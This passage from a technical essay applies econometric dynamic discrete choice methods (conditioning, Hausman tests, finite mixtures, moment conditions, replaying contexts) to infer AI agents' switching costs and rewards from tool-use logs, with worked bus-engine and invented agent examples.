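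In another set of simulations, the buses really were of two types, with replacement costs of 4.5 and 9. Over 14 periods, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.029 for the two-type model and 0.122 for conditioning, so conditioning would need about 18 times as many buses for the same precision. All the simulated data had logistic noise and constant hidden effects, so the results don't show how either method would perform with reasoning traces or changing contexts.

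### Testing for hidden differences

A test named after the economist Jerry Hausman can help an analyst decide whether hidden differences matter. It compares the conditional estimate $\hat\beta_C$ with the estimate $\hat\beta_M$ from a model that assumes no hidden differences:

$$H = \frac{(\hat\beta_C - \hat\beta_M)^2}{\text{Var}(\hat\beta_C) - \text{Var}(\hat\beta_M)}$$

If there are no hidden differences, both estimates approach the true value, and $H$ exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples. If there are hidden differences, $\hat\beta_M$ generally approaches a different value, and $H$ grows with the number of logs. The denominator subtracts the variances because both estimates come from the same data. When the simpler model is right, its estimate is the most precise available and is uncorrelated with the difference between the two estimates.

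In the simulations with normally distributed replacement costs, the test detected the differences in 78% of datasets with seven periods and in all datasets with 14. When the costs were either 8 or 9, it detected them in only 9% of datasets with 14 periods, but ignoring such small differences biased the estimate by only about 4%. The same test can compare conditioning with a two-type model. With normally distributed costs, it rejected the two-type model in 4% of datasets over periods 1 to 7, 31% over periods 1 to 14 and 52% over periods 8 to 21.

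A large $H$ shows that the two estimates disagree but doesn't identify the cause. In an AI agent's logs, drift or non-logistic noise could also make them differ. A small $H$ may only mean that the conditional estimate is imprecise.

### Real bus engines

Aguirregabiria and colleagues also applied the method to John Rust's records of engine replacements at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Of the 104 buses, 45 never had an engine replaced during the data period and so contribute nothing to a conditional estimate. From the other 59, they estimated that maintenance costs level off after three years and that the last annual increase is 1.70, with a standard error of 1.02. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.3 to 3.7.

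Recalculating the estimate from the published histories gives the same 1.70, but even fewer buses affect it than this suggests, only 22. The 27 buses with six years of data drop out because a levelling-off point of three years requires seven years of data. Twenty-one of the 22 had a single replacement, somewhere from the third year to the seventh. If costs did not change between the second and third years of an engine's age, those five timings would be equally likely, and about four of the 21 replacements would fall in the third year. Only one did, and if two had, the estimate would have been 0.96.

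Models without hidden differences gave annual increases of 0.35 to 0.45. The Hausman test does not reject these simpler models (p-values of 0.19 to 0.22), even though the gap between their estimates and the conditional estimate looks large. The comparison also mixes the effect of hidden differences with the effect of when costs level off, which varies among the simpler models. The linear one, for example, lets costs rise for six years. When the simpler models assume that costs level off after three years, they give 2.01 to 2.10, close to the conditional estimate. The gap is therefore weak evidence of hidden differences between the buses.

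### How much data conditioning discards

The number of useful logs depends on how strongly the hidden contexts favour one tool. Suppose the support agent has a switching parameter $\gamma$ of 1 (all numbers for the support and coding agents are invented), and each log covers three steps after an initial use of tool 0. Only the histories (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are informative. The table shows how common they are and how many logs the analyst needs for a standard error of 0.1. As before, $a_i$ is the log odds of tool 1 just after tool 0.

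| $a_i$ | Usable logs | Logs needed with conditioning | Logs needed if $a_i$ were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2,000 | 460 |
| 2 | 14% | 3,700 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 21,000 | 7,600 |

The last column separates two causes of the shortage. When $a_i$ is 4, the agent hardly ever uses tool 0, so any method would need thousands of logs, and not knowing the context effect roughly triples that number. When $a_i$ is 0, not knowing the context effect more than quadruples the number of logs needed.

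An outsider with millions of logs can afford this loss, but an auditor with a few hundred cannot.

### Finite mixtures

A finite mixture assumes that every log comes from one of a few types of context. The analyst estimates how common each type is and how the agent chooses under it. Suppose there are two types and two tools, and choices are independent given the type. Three-step logs have eight possible histories, whose probabilities must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, namely the share of the first type and each type's probability of using tool 1 at each step. Two-step logs would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

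*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2006) extends this argument to more realistic models. Changes in observed circumstances help because each sequence of circumstances adds equations. In simple cases, three steps are enough for identification if the circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough. If each choice also depends on the previous one, six steps can suffice.

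Unlike conditioning, a mixture can identify each type's choice probabilities without logistic noise and lets the types differ in any way that affects their choices. Conditioning combines the switching parameters for the silent and strict prompts of the previous section into one number, but a two-type mixture could recover both from long enough logs.

The main difficulty is knowing how many types there are. A handful may be right if a provider offers five prompt templates, but not if thousands of operators write their own. Estimating a mixture can also miss types in small samples. When Aguirregabiria and colleagues fitted a two-type model to the Madison bus data, it always collapsed to a single type, even with thousands of starting values.

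One possible compromise is to estimate the switching cost by conditioning and use a mixture only for the distribution of contexts. The estimated switching cost then doesn't depend on the assumed types, but predictions for the whole population still do. Short logs also limit how many types the analyst can include. For example, three steps after a given first choice produce eight possible histories, but the same two equations relate their probabilities in every context, so the logs can determine the shares of at most six types.

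*Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (Bunting, 2023) doesn't require the analyst to fix the number of types. Its model lets the weight on an observed attribute vary continuously between contexts. For example, each prompt might make the agent more or less impatient with slow tools. The attribute, here response time, must also vary continuously. An impatient agent's choices change differently with response time than a patient agent's do, so each distribution of weights produces a different pattern of choices in the logs. If the analyst assumes that the number of types is finite, the same argument identifies that number.

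Bunting's result applies to agents that plan, but it requires logistic noise, a known discount factor and one option with a known reward. The hidden type also must not affect how circumstances change from step to step. A prompt that makes the agent ask customers for more detail would break that condition, because it changes what the customers write next.

### Equations that hold in every context

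An analyst can also remove the context effect without grouping histories by a sufficient statistic. The idea is to give each history a weight, chosen so that the weighted probabilities add up to zero whatever the context. Economists call such an equation a moment condition. Honoré and Weidner (2021), in *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, derive these equations for an agent that does not plan and is influenced by both its last choice and an observed attribute $x_t$ with weight $\theta$. For three-step logs that follow a use of tool 0, one of them is

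$$e^{\theta(x_1-x_2)}P(0,1,0) + e^{\theta(x_1-x_3)-\gamma}P(0,1,1) + \{e^{\theta(x_3-x_2)}-1\}P(1,1,0) = P(1,0,0)+P(1,0,1)$$

If the attribute never changes, this equation reduces to the familiar comparison of 0, 1, 1 with 1, 0, 1. When the attribute does change, the equation improves on Honoré and Kyriazidou's version of conditioning because it holds for any values of $x_2$ and $x_3$. Their version could use a log only if the two values were equal or nearly equal.

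Suppose $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and the customer pastes in an error code only at the third step. Conditioning has to discard such logs. The table shows the probabilities under two prompts, with every term of the equation on one side.

| History | Weight | Probability if $a_i = 0$ | Probability if $a_i = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.98% | 0.19% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.135 | 22.02% | 10.31% |
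| 1, 1, 0 | 1.718 | 4.36% | 1.51% |
| 1, 0, then either tool | −1 | 13.45% | 4.18% |

When multiplied by the weights, each column of probabilities sums to zero, apart from rounding. The analyst chooses the $\theta$ and $\gamma$ that bring the corresponding sums in the logs closest to zero. This requires no matching, so the typical error shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, even with continuous attributes. When the last two choices matter, such equations can also provide information about the effect of the most recent one, which conditioning removes.

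For an agent that plans, the equation works only if the change in the attribute doesn't alter the agent's expectations about the future. A passing network fault, for example, meets this condition.

Dobronyi and colleagues extract still more information from the logs. In a logit model, the probability of each history is a polynomial in $A_i = e^{a_i}$ divided by a denominator that all histories share. The unknown distribution of contexts therefore affects the logs only through a few averages of powers of $A_i$. These averages cannot take arbitrary values. For instance, the average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average. Such restrictions rule out some values of $\gamma$ even when no moment condition exists.

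Honoré and Weidner show that two-step logs have no moment conditions in this model, and conditioning also fails on them when the last choice matters. But suppose that $\gamma$ is 1, $a_i$ is −2 in half of the deployments and 2 in the other half, and every log has two steps after a use of tool 0. Applying the restrictions to the history probabilities still puts $\gamma$ between about 0.6 and 1.4, so the analyst would learn that the agent dislikes switching, and roughly how much.

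The approach also covers some noise that isn't logistic, such as a mixture of logistic distributions whose relative scales are known whole numbers. A provider that handles each call at a temperature of either 1 or 0.5 at random, in unknown proportions, would produce such noise. The analyst must still specify the family of noise distributions in advance.

### Effects on probabilities

The effects of the error code and the last choice on probabilities both depend on the prompt. To predict how long an outage will affect tool use, an operator needs the average effect over all deployments.

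Economists long believed that this average required the full distribution of contexts. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that it does not. In the two-tool model, the effect in one deployment is

$$\Lambda(a_i+\gamma) - \Lambda(a_i) = (e^{\gamma}-1)\,\frac{e^{a_i}}{(1+e^{a_i})(1+e^{a_i+\gamma})}$$

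The fraction on the right is the probability that the agent switches tools at the next step and switches back at the one after. This probability is the same whichever tool the agent starts from, so the average effect is $e^\gamma - 1$ times the share of logs that begin with two switches in a row. Estimating $\gamma$ takes three steps after the first recorded choice, so the analyst needs four choices per log.

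If $a_i$ is 0 in half of the deployments and 4 in the other half, about 7.1% of logs begin with two switches. Multiplying this share by 1.72 gives an average effect of 12 percentage points. An operator would expect to see this difference after forcing tool 1 in a random half of the deployments and tool 0 in the rest, then letting the agents choose freely.

A parameter of 1 can never produce an effect above 24.5 percentage points, so Aguirregabiria and Carro overstate the uncertainty when they remark that a positive parameter is compatible with virtually any average effect between 0 and 1. But the range of possible effects is still wide enough that we can infer little about behaviour from the parameter alone.

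The result also holds for planning agents when only the last choice matters, and it covers effects several steps later. But it doesn't predict how a planner would respond to a change in the switching cost itself.

### Running one context many times

An auditor who can start new sessions with a deployed agent can handle the hidden prompt more simply, by running the same scripted task many times in the same deployment. The hidden prompt stays the same across these runs, so the auditor can estimate its effect like any other parameter.

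Suppose one deployment has a thousand sessions of three steps each, all starting from tool 0, and $\gamma$ is 1. The standard error of the estimate of $\gamma$ for that deployment would be about 0.08 if $a_i$ is 0 and about 0.36 if $a_i$ is 4. Fitting a separate context effect caused severe bias in three-step logs, but that bias almost disappears here because 3,000 choices share the effect.

Replaying also relaxes assumptions from the two previous sections. The auditor can estimate the probability of each choice without assuming that the noise is logistic, although converting probabilities into rewards still requires a model of the noise. Replaying in several deployments would show whether $\gamma$ differs between prompts. The auditor could also write a randomly chosen last tool into the transcript to separate a true effect of the last choice from drift or a change of topic.

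The sessions must share a context, so the auditor has to clear the agent's memory between runs, keep the model version fixed, and make sure the simulated customer and tools behave as they do in the logs. Otherwise, the auditor measures the effect of a context that no user encounters.

#### Recovering payoffs that conditioning cannot

Replaying reveals the agent's whole policy in a context, so an analyst can calculate continuation values instead of cancelling them. In the earlier example, the coding agent's payoff from carrying on falls by 1 for each step its notes age, up to three steps. Conditioning could not identify the change in payoff from one step to two because the continuation value also changed.

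Let $\pi(0 \mid d)$ be the probability of re-reading when the notes are $d$ steps old. If the payoff from re-reading is the same at every age, then the soft Bellman equation gives

$$w_i(3) - w_i(2) = \delta \ln \frac{\pi(0 \mid 2)}{\pi(0 \mid 3)}$$

When the context effect is 4 and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent re-reads two-step-old notes 57% of the time and three-step-old notes 78% of the time. Planning therefore contributes 0.9 × ln(0.57/0.78), or about −0.29, to the log ratio. Conditioning would give a log ratio of −1.29 for this context, and subtracting −0.29 leaves −1, the true change in payoff.

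The calculation depends on a known discount factor, an agent that plans correctly and a constant payoff from re-reading, so errors in the model of planning can now affect the answer.

### Reading the choice probabilities

Someone who can run the model's weights, as Buchanan and Foster did, or whose access includes token probabilities, may not need to sample at all. If the agent names its tool in a single token, $\gamma$ in a given context is the difference between two log odds, one read with tool 0 as the previous choice and the other with tool 1. This calculation has no sampling error. An agent that reasons first still needs many runs, because each reasoning trace leads to different final probabilities.

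Even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward function, because potential shaping changes the rewards but leaves the policy unchanged. Some quantities, including differences in value between policies, are still the same for every reward function that fits the policy, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show for value differences in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Over a whole session, the potentials that shaping adds and subtracts cancel, except for the starting state's. That term is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the difference.

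The analyst can therefore use the logarithm of the agent's own choice probability as a stand-in for the reward. For example, with a context effect of 1, a switching cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the support agent moves from tool 0 to tool 1 with probability 63.7% and, once there, stays with probability 92.8%.

- Always using tool 1 has a discounted total of ln 0.637 + 9 × ln 0.928, or about −1.1.
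- Always using tool 0 has a total of 10 × ln 0.363, or about −10.1.

The difference is 9, as it is under both the original reward function and the shaped one shown with it in an earlier section. An auditor can therefore tell how strongly the agent prefers one fixed policy to another without determining the agent's penalty for each switch.

van der Laan and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for such differences when a flexible machine-learning model estimates the policy. But they assume that the analyst observes the whole state. In logs pooled over hidden prompts, the estimated policy would be a blend that no single deployment follows, and the stand-in reward would inherit the error. Their method therefore becomes useful after something else has dealt with the hidden context.

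### Changing how the environment responds

Shaping depends on which states follow which actions. If those dynamics change while the rewards stay the same, many reward functions that fitted before no longer fit. Data from two environments can therefore often determine the reward up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues showed.

Suppose an operator changes the support software so that it reopens the customer's account after half of all steps. The agent then starts the next step as if it had just used tool 0. The table compares planners that use the original reward function with planners that use the shaped one. Before the change, the planners behaved identically.

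| Reward function | Moves from tool 0 to tool 1, before | Moves from tool 0 to tool 1, after | Stays with tool 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 56% | 90% |
| Shaped | 64% | 68% | 94% |

The operator can now tell the two apart, and would have detected any other potential too. Let $D$ be the difference in potential between having last used tool 1 and having last used tool 0. Shaping changes the relative reward of choosing tool 1 by $0.9D$ in the original environment, but by only $0.45D$ in the new one, because the agent now keeps its position only half of the time. These amounts are equal only if $D$ is zero. Using both environments, the operator could therefore identify the cost of switching in each direction, rather than only the sum of the two costs, which is all that can be identified from either environment alone.

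Conditioning can't use this evidence. In both environments, the next state depends only on the current choice and on chance, so continuation values cancel as before. If the analyst leaves out every session in which the log records the account as reopened, the log ratio of the probability of 0, 1, 1 to that of 1, 0, 1 is 2 for both reward functions, before and after the change. The overall rate of tool use separates the functions, but conditioning attributes that rate to the context. The operator therefore has to measure the rate in the same context under both dynamics, for example by replaying the context.

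The agent must also respond to the new dynamics as a planner would. A policy trained in the old environment may repeat what it learned there, and its unchanged choices would then give no information about its rewards. Telling a language-model agent about the change may help, but the added prompt text could shift its choices for other reasons. Retraining avoids that problem, but the operator is then studying a new policy.

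### What different kinds of access allow

The methods fall into three groups by what the analyst can do. In the table, "down to shaping" means that the method recovers a whole policy, which leaves potential shaping as the main ambiguity in rewards that depend on the state and action.

| Access | Method | Hidden context | Ambiguity about rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with logs | Conditional likelihood | Cancels if constant | Remains, except in certain contrasts |
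| Outsider with logs | Moment conditions, shape restrictions | Cancels, or leaves bounds | Remains, except in certain contrasts |
| Outsider with logs | Average effects | Averages out | Remains |
| Outsider with logs | Finite mixtures | Sorted into types | Down to shaping |
| Auditor who can query the agent | Replaying a context | Held fixed | Down to shaping |
| Auditor who can query the agent | Replaying under changed dynamics | Held fixed | Often down to a constant |
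| Developer | Reading choice probabilities | Held fixed | Down to shaping |
| Developer | Reading them under changed dynamics | Held fixed | Often down to a constant |

The boundaries are not strict. Some providers give auditors token probabilities. An outsider may also have logs from before and after a software change, and could use that change with a mixture model to narrow down the rewards, provided the same types of context were present throughout.

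An outsider who wants only a switching cost has good reason to start with conditioning and then check the estimate against moment conditions. A mixture model is more attractive when logs are scarce or when prompts probably change the switching cost itself. A mixture can be more accurate than conditioning even with the wrong number of types, so a disagreement between the two in a small sample doesn't show which one is wrong.

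An auditor rarely has the budget to replay every deployment a thousand times, but replaying a random sample would test the premise behind the outsider's estimate, that $\gamma$ is similar across deployments. If $\gamma$ is similar across the sample, conditioning can estimate it from everyone's logs. If it varies widely, the auditor should report the range instead of a pooled number.

A developer can often avoid the problem by recording the system prompt, the contents of memory and the model version with each log. These are then observed, and only the users' own traits remain hidden. Developers also know the reward they used in training, but the agent may have learned something different from it.
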